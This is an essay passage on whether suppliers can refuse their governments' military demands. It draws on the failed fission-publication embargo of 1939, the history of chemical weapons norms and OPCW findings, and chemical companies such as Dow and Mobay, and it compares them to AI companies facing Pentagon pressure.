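A refusal achieves little if others do not join in, as the physicist Leo Szilard found in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the following spring Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on fission because it might lead to a weapon. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and the embargo failed.

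Szilard then proposed that journals accept papers, so that authors could prove who had been first, but delay printing some of them until it was safe. *We've Been Here Before* recounts that this plan also depended on goodwill and nobody could enforce it. When articles on fission in the *Physical Review* became scarcer as a result, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists took the silence as confirmation that fission had military uses and pressed their government harder to act.

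Szilard needed every capable group to agree, and by September 1939 scientists in at least five countries had recognised that fission might make a weapon. Companies that refuse to supply a military have the same problem, because the military can turn to any capable company that doesn't refuse.

### Illustration: the chance that every supplier refuses

Suppose n companies could supply a product and each independently refuses with probability 0.8. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.64 for two companies and 0.41 for four. Four AI companies signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025. For a 90 percent chance that all four refuse, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.97.

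In practice one company's decision affects the next company's. If the first company's refusal lowers the second's chance of refusing from 0.8 to 0.5, the chance that both refuse falls from 0.64 to 0.40. If the refusal instead raises the second's chance to 0.95, the chance that both refuse rises to 0.76.

Refusals discourage further refusals when they leave more money for the companies that remain. Suppose four companies can share a contract worth 12 equally, and the work costs each of them 5 in lost staff and reputation. If all four take part, each receives 3, which is less than the cost. If one drops out, the others receive 4 each, which is still too little. Once two have dropped out, the remaining two receive 6 each and gain by staying, so the military gets its product even though every company dislikes the work.

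A shared floor, meaning a limit that all suppliers promise to keep, can reverse this effect if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. A company is most tempted to break it when all the others refuse, because it would then collect the whole 12. After subtracting the ordinary cost of 5, it would gain 7, so the penalty has to be more than 7. The bargaining view therefore needs institutions, because someone has to impose the penalty. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that companies in the same industry can impose on one another.

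Companies may also refuse together because they face the same public mood or hire from the same small group of researchers. If each company still has a 0.8 chance of refusing, these common causes can raise the chance of a unanimous refusal to at most 0.8.

The calculation treats every supplier as equally good. But a military might reject a much weaker model, and replacing one it already uses takes time. The more the military values a company's product over the next best one, the more it loses if that company refuses.

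### How far states depend on companies, and companies on their staff

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, studied technologies that have uses throughout the economy and matter for national security. Leung modelled relations between the state, firms and researchers as such a technology matures, and compared the model with the history of US aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography.

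All three technologies moved from early promise through commercial growth to consolidation and conflict, though at different speeds. Leung dates the first phase to 1957–91 for aerospace but to 1970–80 for cryptography. The state relies on firms for the best commercial technology, and both fund research. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop firms and researchers from spreading it to foreign adversaries.

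Leung argues that global companies with commercial goals now develop the most important technologies, whereas states once did much of the leading research in their own laboratories. This makes the state more dependent on these companies, but it still writes the rules under which they operate.

In 2019 Leung predicted that AI companies would come under more pressure to serve national defence. Some would face criticism from the public and their own researchers, while others would sell to the state with little friction. The Pentagon's contracts and its dispute with Anthropic fit this prediction well. The prediction deserves more weight than an explanation fitted to the events afterwards, although it generalises from only three American technologies.

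Leung also expected researchers' political influence to shrink, despite employee protests at AI companies, such as those at Google in 2018. Haydn Belfield studied how the AI community has tried to shape the technology's effects on society. Sundaram reports that Belfield describes open letters, conferences and worker organising as forms of "activism". Belfield includes students and campaigners in this community, as well as engineers. These groups have different kinds of leverage, because campaigners can embarrass a company but only its staff can stop working for it.

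Employees who threaten to resign have more leverage if their employer can't easily replace them, and especially if they might join a competitor. That leverage would shrink if many other people could do the work, or if AI systems took over more of it. But staff can usually pressure only their own employer. If that company gives in and drops a military contract, a rival whose staff don't object can take it.

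Scientists who had been essential to a weapons programme also soon lost their influence. After the Second World War, American physicists helped to win civilian control of nuclear technology. Within a few years, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser, the FBI and a congressional committee were attacking their main organisation with selective leaks and allegations of Communist sympathies.

### Whether being indispensable protects a supplier

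The two views differ most clearly about a company that the military cannot replace and whose pledge has no legal backing. On the institutional view, the pledge is still fragile, because the company can abandon it without penalty when the military offers more money or new managers take over. Being the only supplier even lets the company charge more for giving in. On the simplest version of the bargaining view, the pledge can hold as long as the managers want to keep it, because the military has no other supplier.

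But a state that can't buy what it needs has a reason to take it. The US government can use the Defense Production Act, and it has gone further with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default and gave the government a monopoly over fissile materials within the country, so private companies could no longer own these materials or refuse to supply them.

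A supplier's position may therefore be strongest when replacing it would be slow and expensive but not impossible. Dropping the supplier would then hurt the military, but perhaps not enough to make compulsion worth a court fight. Compulsion also works better for finished products than for continuing research. A government can seize a stock of steel, but it is much harder to make reluctant researchers keep improving a model, since they can resign or do the work badly. Seizing a finished model is more like seizing steel, though the model becomes less useful once a better one is available.

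Law discourages a chemical firm from polluting through the threat of state penalties, but a company that refuses a military needs the law to protect it from the state, for example through a court that can overturn a blacklisting. Institutions might therefore support a pledge even where no law forbids the military use itself. How much they would help is uncertain, because the two courts that ruled on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

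The most informative historical cases are those where a supplier refused the military, was hard to replace, and had no legal duty to refuse. Some chemical companies come close to meeting these conditions. If such a supplier held out for years, that would count against the claim that pledges need a law behind them. If it gave in for money even though the military had no alternative, that would count against the simple bargaining view. If the state used force, being hard to replace would have endangered the supplier instead of protecting it.

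An AI company's bargaining power may change quickly, because the company is indispensable only until a competitor releases a model that is about as good. If its pledge, contract and staff stayed the same after that, the institutional view implies that it would still have nearly as much reason to keep its word, although it might lose business to the competitor. On the bargaining view, keeping its word would no longer stop the military from getting what it wants.

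## Whether stigma or fear of retaliation kept chemical weapons out of use

Governments have used poison gas, renounced it, stockpiled it and lied about using it. Because their behavior has varied, gas is a better test of the usefulness and stigma explanations than the unbroken record of nuclear non-use. The history begins with a ban that failed within sixteen years.

### How the 1899 declaration failed at Ypres

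In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC treaty database), the signatories agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This wording did not cover shells that also scattered shrapnel, because they had more than one purpose, or gas cylinders, because they were not projectiles.

Germany tried the first gap in October 1914, when its artillery fired shrapnel shells that also held an irritant powder. They had so little effect that the French troops apparently did not notice. The chemist Fritz Haber, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin, then proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. This was partly practical, since Germany was short of shells and a shell held little gas, but it also allowed German officials to argue that they had kept to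 the declaration. Haber recruited scientists for the new gas troops and went to the front to supervise the work.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders containing about 150 tonnes of chlorine. *How Did the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom Campaign against Chemical Warfare* (Sobek, 2001) puts the toll at 5,000 dead and twice as many injured, though some later estimates put the dead at only 800 to 1,400. The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the German army had not brought up enough reserves to exploit it. Britain replied with chlorine at Loos that September. By the end of the war the two sides had used more than 100,000 tonnes of gas, which killed about 90,000 people by the usual estimate.

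The argument about cylinders was weak because the Hague Regulations, which Germany had also accepted, banned poison in war however an army delivered it. The commentary in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the declaration as one application of that older rule. German officials also said that France had used gas first, meaning tear gas. The norm collapsed even though these officials were disputing how it applied and did not deny that it bound them.

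Before the gas attack at Ypres, some Germans felt shame about using the weapon and some feared retaliation, but the hope of breaking the stalemate overrode their objections. The chemist Otto Hahn recalled telling Haber that gas would break the Hague rules, and Haber answering that the French had already begun and that gas would save lives by ending the war sooner. General Berthold von Deimling, whose corps had to carry out the attack, later wrote that poisoning the enemy like rats had repelled him, but that the chance of taking Ypres had outweighed his scruples. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army nearby, warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and that the prevailing wind blew towards the Germans.

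The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed the gap in the wording by covering any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whatever the container. Haber's cylinders support Scharre and Lamberth's point that rules last longer when they name a purpose instead of a technical detail.

### Chemists lobbied for gas

In 1922 the US Senate approved the Washington treaty, which included a ban on gas, by 72 votes to none. President Coolidge expected the Geneva Protocol to pass as easily, but the Senate did not debate it until December 1926, eighteen months after the signing. By then its opponents, including the American chemical profession, had campaigned against the ban.

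According to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, General Amos Fries, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, led a lobby that included the chemical industry, veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society. At least 500 of the Society's members had served in Fries's organisation during the war. An August 1925 report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, describes the Society's meeting in Los Angeles, where more than a thousand members passed resolutions calling the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety. They said it would bring back the "old butchery" and hinder military research.

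The claim that gas was humane rested on British army figures in which only 3 percent of gas casualties died, compared with 40 percent of those hurt by other weapons. Historians now contest these figures, and doctors at the time knew little about the lasting effects of gas. The Society wrote to every senator. After three days of debate, the State Department withdrew the protocol without a vote, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

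The regular armed forces were less hostile to the ban than the chemists were. The War Department and the Navy both leaned towards the treaty, but the administration never asked for their support. General John Pershing, who had commanded American forces in France, wanted gas abolished as a cruel and improper use of science. The people with the most to lose from a ban were those whose budgets and standing depended on gas, many of them scientists.

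Some chemists disagreed with the Society, including Gertrud Woker of Switzerland, who campaigned against gas with the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The Society changed sides in September 1970, but only after President Nixon had asked the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Diplomats, some generals and peace campaigners created and defended the norm against gas over the chemical profession's opposition, so a norm can survive the hostility of the experts it restrains. The case also shows that a technical profession may not resist military demand when the military is paying for its research.

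### Why armies did not use gas on the main fronts of the Second World War

By 1939 every major power expected gas attacks. Governments issued millions of masks to civilians, and armies built up large stocks of chemical weapons. Yet no army used gas on any significant scale in Europe, even as the fighting became more brutal in almost every other respect.

Fear of retaliation explains much of why chemical weapons stayed out of use. *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare* recounts that Britain and the United States began openly threatening massive retaliation in 1942. Germany by then had tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, and eventually made about 12,000 tonnes of it. Otto Ambros, an industrial chemist, later testified that he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make it too. He was wrong, so fear of retaliation may have restrained Germany partly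 because its leaders overestimated the Allies' weapons.

Gas was also poorly suited to the war. It had been most useful against men stuck in trenches, but the German army relied on speed and would have had to advance through ground it had contaminated. The army also moved most of its supplies by horse, and horses are hard to protect from gas.

The evidence for stigma is mixed. President Roosevelt declared in 1943 that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, and in the same statement promised to use it if the enemy did first. In Britain in June 1940, General John Dill proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops if they landed on the beaches. A member of Dill's staff objected that some people would then wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill supported the plan anyway. If Germany had invaded, Britain might well have used gas first, even though Germany could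 have retaliated with gas.

Churchill tried again in July 1944, asking for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on German cities and calling it absurd to consider morality. The military planners advised against using gas because it would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. In the earlier formula, Churchill set stigma (S) close to zero, but Britain still held back because the gain (B) was small and the retaliation term (r·L) was large.

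### Legro's comparison of gas, submarines and bombers

Studying gas alone cannot show whether fear, low usefulness or stigma kept it out of use, because all three favoured restraint on the main fronts. Jeffrey Legro's 1997 article *Which Norms Matter?* therefore compares three limits that states had discussed between the wars: the ban on gas and the rules against sinking merchant ships without warning and bombing civilians.

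Legro judged the strength of each norm by three qualities that an observer could assess before the war began. Specificity is how clear and simple the rule is. Durability is how long it has existed and how well it has survived violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomacy. If norms work directly, the strongest norms should produce the most restraint.

| Limit | Strength by 1939 | What happened |
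| --- | --- | --- |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Strongest: a clear protocol of 1936 with wide support | Germany soon abandoned the rules, and the United States did so within hours of Pearl Harbor |
| First use of gas | Middling: a simple rule, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it and Italy had broken it | The main powers kept to it against one another |
| Bombing of civilians | Weakest: draft rules of 1923 that never became a treaty | Limits held for some months, then both sides bombed cities |

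The ranking fits the weak rules on bombing but puts the other two in the wrong order. Fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain the table either, since Britain and Germany could each retaliate by bombing the other's cities and sinking the other's ships.

Legro credits the culture of military organisations, meaning the beliefs officers share about how to win a war. Those beliefs shape what a service buys and trains for, how it interprets the enemy's actions, and which options it can offer politicians in a crisis. The German navy saw submarines as a way to cut off British trade, and surfacing to warn merchant crews, as the rules required, would have defeated the purpose. The British navy saw submarines mainly as support for its battle fleet and kept to the rules for longer. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, whereas the German air force put more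 weight on helping the army. Neither country's army had much place for gas in the war it planned to fight.

The comparison between countries is the best part of the study. Britain and Germany faced the same submarine rules but behaved differently, so the strength of the rules cannot explain the difference. But the study covers only three norms and a handful of countries, so one doubtful score can change the result. Britain also had fewer enemy merchant ships to sink, which may explain some of the difference.

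Military culture also needs explaining. The German army fired enormous numbers of gas shells in 1918, but twenty years later it treated gas as marginal. The shift to mobile warfare partly explains this change. Price and Tannenwald argue that the Treaty of Versailles, which forbade Germany to make gas, and gas's bad reputation may also have contributed. If so, stigma influenced decisions about training and equipment in the 1920s and 1930s, and officers in 1940 inherited the results of those decisions.

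Legro's account matters for AI because it treats military routine as more important than principle in determining whether limits hold. A limit is safest when a military has never built its plans around what the limit forbids. Once officers train with a tool every day, even a clear and popular rule against using it may fail, as the submarine rules did.

### When the target could not reply in kind

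The table compares wars that the same or similar governments fought against enemies with little means of retaliating and against enemies that could retaliate.

| Possible user and target | Could the target retaliate? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Hardly | Japanese troops used gas repeatedly |
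| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | Yes | No use on any scale |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | Hardly | Planners considered gas, but the United States did not use it |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Hardly | Iraqi forces used mustard gas and nerve agents |
| Iraq against the US-led coalition, 1991 | Yes, with nuclear weapons if it chose | Iraq did not use its gas |
| Syria against rebel areas, from 2013 | No | Government forces used sarin and chlorine |

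Japan and Iraq are the most telling cases because each government used gas against a weak enemy and withheld it from a strong one. The stigma on gas was the same in Japan's war against China as in its war against the United States. In June 1942, Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally.

Other governments knew that Iraq was using chemical weapons. UN investigators confirmed mustard gas and tabun in 1984, but the attacks continued for four more years, and in March 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed up to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Iranian casualties from the attacks numbered in the tens of thousands. By the 1990s another fifteen to twenty states were stockpiling chemical weapons, according to *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*. Some of them had presumably concluded that a country without chemical weapons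 could not rely on stigma to protect it.

A defender of the stigma view can answer that users also looked down on their victims, as Italy did the Ethiopians and Japanese officers often did the Chinese. Because the victims were usually both despised and unable to retaliate, it is hard to tell which condition removed the restraint. In 1945 the United States was fighting an enemy that its propaganda dehumanised and that could barely retaliate. Gas would have worked well against Japanese soldiers in caves on Iwo Jima, but Roosevelt opposed using it first. However, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, reportedly said later that the main obstacle had been the British, who feared that Germany would respond by gassing Britain. Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended that fear, and three months later the United States used atomic bombs on Japan.

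The table is also biased toward wars in which someone used gas, since people remember those. In many civil and colonial wars since 1945, a government fought an enemy that had no gas, and in most of those wars nobody used it. Some of those governments had no chemical weapons or no use for them, but the United States had huge stocks during the Korean and Vietnam wars and did not use lethal gas in either. In Vietnam it did use tear gas to drive fighters out of tunnels, and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover such agents.

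Fear of retaliation seems to best explain which enemies a government willing to use gas will spare, but it does much less to explain why so few governments have been willing to use it.

### Findings up to 2026

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the 1993 convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its air force then continued chemical attacks, using chlorine, which has so many civilian uses that no treaty could ban possession of it.

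The OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The cylinder burst near a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name and affecting dozens more. The investigators examined over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and tested whether the scene could have been staged. They found nothing concrete to support the former government's account. They establish facts, but cannot convict anyone or rule that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention.

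The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) counts six attacks that the OPCW's team has attributed to Bashar al-Assad's forces. Three took place at Latamneh in March 2017, and the others at Kafr Zeita, Saraqib and Douma.

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors full access for the first time. They soon found that Syria's 2013 declaration had been false. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported in May that they had located dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 such bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the organisation, said in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that he doubts any declaration will ever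 be completely accurate. Inspectors had some of the strongest powers under any arms treaty, but they could not expose all of this while Assad was in power.

Two other wars have produced allegations of chemical weapons use. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that it had recorded more than 12,500 incidents in which Russian forces used hazardous chemical munitions. That is Ukraine's own count, but OPCW-designated laboratories have confirmed CS, a tear gas, in samples from Ukraine. The convention lets police use CS but bans it as a method of warfare. Russia accuses Ukraine of breaking the convention too.

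Sudan's army has been accused of using chlorine in the civil war. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that The Washington Post had obtained videos, documents and messages pointing to a secret chlorine stockpile, bomb tests and a list of targets. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was still examining the matter in late November 2026.

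### What denials are worth as evidence

Most of these governments hid or denied their use of gas, as Price's account of the stigma would predict. Italy officially admitted it only in 1996. Japanese commanders ordered their troops to hide the evidence. When OPCW investigators blamed Syria for the attack on Saraqib, the Syrian foreign ministry said it "categorically denies" using poison gas anywhere in the country, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Sudan responded to the allegations by affirming its commitment to the convention and citing an investigation by its own national committee, according to its state news agency's report *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (allAfrica, 2026).

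Such denials do not show that a government expects the truth to do it much harm, since lying is easy. A government that does expect harm may fear sanctions or foreign air strikes rather than shame. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018 after gas attacks. But foreign governments punish gas attacks and overlook many deadlier attacks with conventional weapons because gas carries a stigma, so part of what looks like fear of retaliation comes from the norm against gas.

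The diplomatic penalties have been mild. Syria lost its voting rights in the OPCW in 2021, eight years after the Ghouta attack, and regained them under its new government in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Sudan will lose its seat on the Executive Council in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). This may not be a punishment, because Rwanda is losing its seat at the same time.

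The need for secrecy probably limits the use of gas more than these penalties do. A government that has to deny an attack cannot easily train its whole army to use gas. It also has a reason to choose chlorine or tear gas, which are easier to explain away than sarin but usually much less deadly. The stigma on gas may therefore have saved more lives by making attacks smaller and less frequent than by preventing them. Stigma has this effect only while outsiders have a fair chance of finding out, and they took more than nine years to name who was responsible at Kafr Zeita.

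## Whether chemical companies could refuse their own governments

In 1926 the American chemical profession helped defeat the Geneva Protocol in the Senate, but by 1990 two American chemical companies were refusing to sell the Army an ingredient of nerve gas. Several manufacturers had learned from the Vietnam War that supplying the military could harm them, and one had learned that it was not free to refuse. These companies are probably the closest historical match to AI developers because they were private, sold mainly to civilians, and made products that the armed forces also wanted.

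### Agent Orange and the Defense Production Act

Agent Orange was a mixture of two commercial weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, which US forces sprayed over Vietnam to strip forests and destroy crops. One manufacturer, Hercules, wanted all the business, according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996), but the Defense Department also wanted to hire Wm. T. Thompson. Thompson already made herbicides from both chemicals, but it declined to bid. The Federal Circuit (1994), the appeals court that hears contract claims against the government, wrote that officials then invoked the Defense Production Act to require Thompson to supply Agent Orange under two contracts, in April 1967 and May 1968. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the same law in 2026.

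A company that is able to fill a priority order under the Act must accept it, and deliberate refusal is a crime. The government could compel Thompson fairly easily because the military supplied the formula and manufacturing instructions and needed only the company's equipment and labour. Thompson is not known to have had any rule against military sales, so the episode shows how the state could overcome a supplier's reluctance, but not how it would have treated a refusal on principle.

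Much of the evidence of compulsion comes from lawsuits in which the manufacturers had a reason to stress it. Veterans who blamed Agent Orange for their illnesses sued its makers, and in 1984 seven companies agreed to pay them $180 million. Hercules and Thompson then tried to recover their costs from the government. At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hercules, Incorporated v. United States*, their lawyer said the companies had made the defoliant "under the threat of civil and criminal penalties". That claim fits Thompson but is harder to believe of Hercules, which signed fifteen contracts in four years and wanted more.

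The companies argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover such losses, and that by dictating the formula it had vouched for the product. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to two in *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996). The Act did not help the companies either. The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that the Act protects a supplier only from customers whose orders it delays to serve the government first. So the state could force a company to make a product and leave it to pay when people said the product had harmed them. A company that fears this has good reason to stay out of a line of work before the military comes to depend on it.

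### Dow keeps making napalm

Dow Chemical bid to make napalm when the Air Force asked it to, rather than limiting military use of its products. Napalm is jellied petrol. In 1965 the Air Force adopted a new formula that contained polystyrene, and Dow was a leading producer of that plastic. In a 1967 statement, *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*, the company's president, Ted Doan, put the previous year's napalm sales at about $5 million, or less than half of one percent of total sales. Contakes and Jashinsky (2016) add in *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work* that only ten employees worked on napalm and that none of Dow's three top executives knew about the work when the protests began.

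Over the next three years Dow faced 226 major campus disturbances, its public relations director, Ned Brandt, said in an interview held by the Science History Institute. Protesters boycotted Saran Wrap, Dow's best-known consumer product. Time's *Students Ire Against Fire* reported that 250 Harvard students barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours. The share of the public that had heard of Dow rose from 38 percent before the protests to more than 90 percent afterwards.

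None of this seems to have done Dow much immediate harm. Doan detected no effect on sales, and the number of recruiting interviews rose. In London, activists got hold of the office's staff list and tried to persuade employees to resign in protest, but according to Brandt, none did. Doan and Brandt both had reasons to play down the damage, but Time also found that Dow was recruiting graduates at about the same pace as the year before.

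Doan argued mainly that Dow should make what soldiers needed in wartime if it could. He rejected the comparison with German industrialists who had followed Nazi orders, because he thought the US government still answered to its people. He wrote that Dow would stop supporting the government if despotic leaders took over. In 1969 he told protesters that he would do all he could to get Dow out of the contract if they could prove that the military was using napalm mainly on civilians.

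It is hard to see how anyone could have met that condition. Dow relied on assurances from Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and on doctors who had seen few napalm burns in Vietnamese hospitals. Contakes and Jashinsky criticise the company for not asking about the rules of engagement, which let US forces treat villagers as part of the enemy unless they moved to designated settlements or drove out the guerrillas. An attack could comply with those rules and still kill the people Doan was worried about. A supplier that sets conditions on how its product is used needs some way to check whether they are met, and Dow got most of its information from the customer.

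The protests may have had more effect on other companies. According to Michigan State University Press's description of *Growth Company*, an insider's history of Dow, the company was the only one in the US that did not back off from making napalm. By 1967 it was the only producer. The military needed only one willing supplier, so it mattered little how many others had left.

Time's *Dow Drops Napalm* reported that Dow's napalm contract expired in May 1969 and that production stopped so quietly that students were still harassing the company's recruiters months later. Rumours spread that Dow had deliberately bid too high, but Contakes and Jashinsky found no evidence of this in the company's official history. Either way, the supply of napalm continued. A list of contracts in Science for the People's *Who Are the Mad Bombers?* shows that American Electric, a California company, received an order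 for 4.5 million pounds of napalm that July and another worth $9.2 million in October.

### Most large companies stay out of nerve gas

The memory of Vietnam affected companies' decisions more in the 1980s than the protests had during the war. President Nixon had halted the production of chemical weapons in 1969, and the Reagan administration wanted to resume it with binary weapons, which carry two less dangerous chemicals that mix in flight to form a nerve agent. Government arsenals had made most of the earlier nerve gas, but the Army now planned to award private companies $1.5 billion in contracts.

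Olin was the only Fortune 500 chemical company to bid on making poison gas. *The Bidding to Make Poison Gas* (Keller, 1985) found that Dow, Monsanto and Union Carbide were not interested. Neither was DuPont, which was making plutonium for nuclear weapons and so can hardly have objected to weapons of mass destruction in general.

These companies described their decision as a business judgement. The Army would need little once it had filled its stockpile, and the chemicals had no larger commercial market. But executives also remembered the boycotts and the Agent Orange settlement, and a former Dow executive summed up the attitude as "who needs it". Dow's managers still blamed the government for the settlement.

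The companies that did bid had less to lose. A spokesman for Vertac, a small herbicide maker in Memphis, said it did not have to worry about housewives boycotting its products. Olin already made ammunition, and its consumer business was mostly skis and swimming pool chemicals. This is roughly what the theory of clubs would predict. Restraint benefited companies whose customers could punish them, and the Army found suppliers without such customers.

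The large companies stayed out of the business even though the government was moving towards production. It did not need to compel them, because Olin and Vertac were competing for the work. Production resumed in 1987.

### The Army runs out of thionyl chloride

The Army needed thionyl chloride, an ordinary industrial chemical used in pesticides and plastics, to make the nerve agent sarin for its binary artillery shells. In January 1990 the Army used up a supply that dated from the 1950s. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) reported that production at the Army's arsenal in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, then stopped, and that the Pentagon had until 2 June to find 160,000 pounds of the chemical or risk losing its funding.

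Only two American companies, Occidental Chemical and Mobay (a subsidiary of the German company Bayer), made that much of it. Both refused to sell, citing company rules against sales that would contribute to chemical weapons. Mobay's spokesman told Time that getting involved would not be ethical.

On 27 March the Pentagon confirmed that it was considering forcing the chemical companies to sell. It could use the Defense Production Act, but the Commerce Department had not yet issued any order, according to the Roanoke Times' *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990). The Army was also looking for other suppliers, but a Pentagon spokesman declined to name them.

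Compulsion would have embarrassed the Bush administration. The previous autumn, President Bush had called at the United Nations for worldwide chemical disarmament. His administration had then banned American companies from selling weapons ingredients to Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. It had also pressed a German and an Indian company to cancel a sale of 257 tons of thionyl chloride to Iran. Dante Fascell, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that preparing to resume production "puts us in a tough position with other countries". Mobay had its own reason to be cautious, because German prosecutors were investigating its parent company over equipment sold to Iran.

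On 1 June, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. In July the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, withdrew his request for new production money and prepared to mothball the plants. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report published that September by Congress's audit office, still listed the shortage of thionyl chloride as unresolved. So if the government ever issued an order, the order had not ended the shortage by the time the programme was ending.

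The refusal was one of several obstacles. The same report describes a canister supplier that had fallen months behind and a new chemical plant that was about a year late. Congress had made $47 million of funding conditional on fixing both problems, and the Army could not have met those conditions even with all the thionyl chloride it wanted. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*, a Senate aide said Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the programme if Cheney had not. Mobay and Occidental probably delayed some production, but the shells would very likely have been cancelled even if the companies had not refused.

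### Sales to Iraq

Western companies were much less careful about selling to foreign governments. In the 1980s Iraq built its chemical arsenal largely from imported materials and equipment. German firms helped equip its main production complex near Samarra, which they said they believed was a pesticide plant. In 1983 a Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum sold about 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a Dutch trading company, which passed it on to Iraq. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but also to make mustard gas. Another Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, shipped Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of it, and in 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Iranian sources cited by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment attributed some 5,000 deaths to Iraq's chemical attacks.

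Few governments required a licence to export such chemicals when the sales began. A manufacturer could honestly say that it had sold an ordinary product to an ordinary trader, and if it became suspicious and refused, it could expect a competitor to take the order. Mobay and Occidental knew that their customer was the Army and what it wanted to make, but traders hid the customer and its purpose from the manufacturers that supplied Iraq. Even a company with a firm rule against weapons work might not have known when to apply it.

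After UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using gas, several governments introduced export controls, but they controlled different chemicals, so a buyer could go to whichever country had left an ingredient off its list. Australia proposed that governments coordinate, and fifteen of them met in Brussels in June 1985. The resulting arrangement, known as the Australia Group, is not based on a treaty. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals and equipment, and each member licenses exports under its own law. If one member refuses a sale on proliferation grounds, the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first.

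This sets a common minimum standard, which competing companies find hard to create for themselves. When governments refuse licences together, all the companies in those countries lose the sale. The arrangement is still voluntary for member states and does not bind others. India, where one of the companies in the thionyl chloride deal with Iran was based, joined only in 2018. The controls also came too late to disarm Iraq.

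### How plant inspections work, and why companies accepted them

The Chemical Weapons Convention went further by putting civilian factories under international inspection. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them.

| Schedule | Examples | What applies to civilian plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: little use except as weapons | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost no production, apart from small amounts for research, medicine and protection |
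| 2: some civilian use | Thiodiglycol | Yearly declarations, usually above 1 tonne for ingredients, and inspections above ten times that amount |
| 3: made in large quantities | Thionyl chloride, phosgene | Yearly declarations above 30 tonnes, and inspections above 200 tonnes |

A company reports its production to its own government, which passes the information to the OPCW. The OPCW chooses plants to visit and gives two days' notice for Schedule 2 plants or five days' for Schedule 3. Inspectors check whether the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A member that suspects cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no member did so in the convention's first twenty-five years.

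American industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, despite the paperwork and the risk to trade secrets. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* cites a government estimate that about 1,000 US companies handled enough Schedule 3 chemicals to be affected. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries endorsed a global ban on chemical weapons. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade association behind Responsible Care, lobbied for the treaty until the Senate approved it in 1997.

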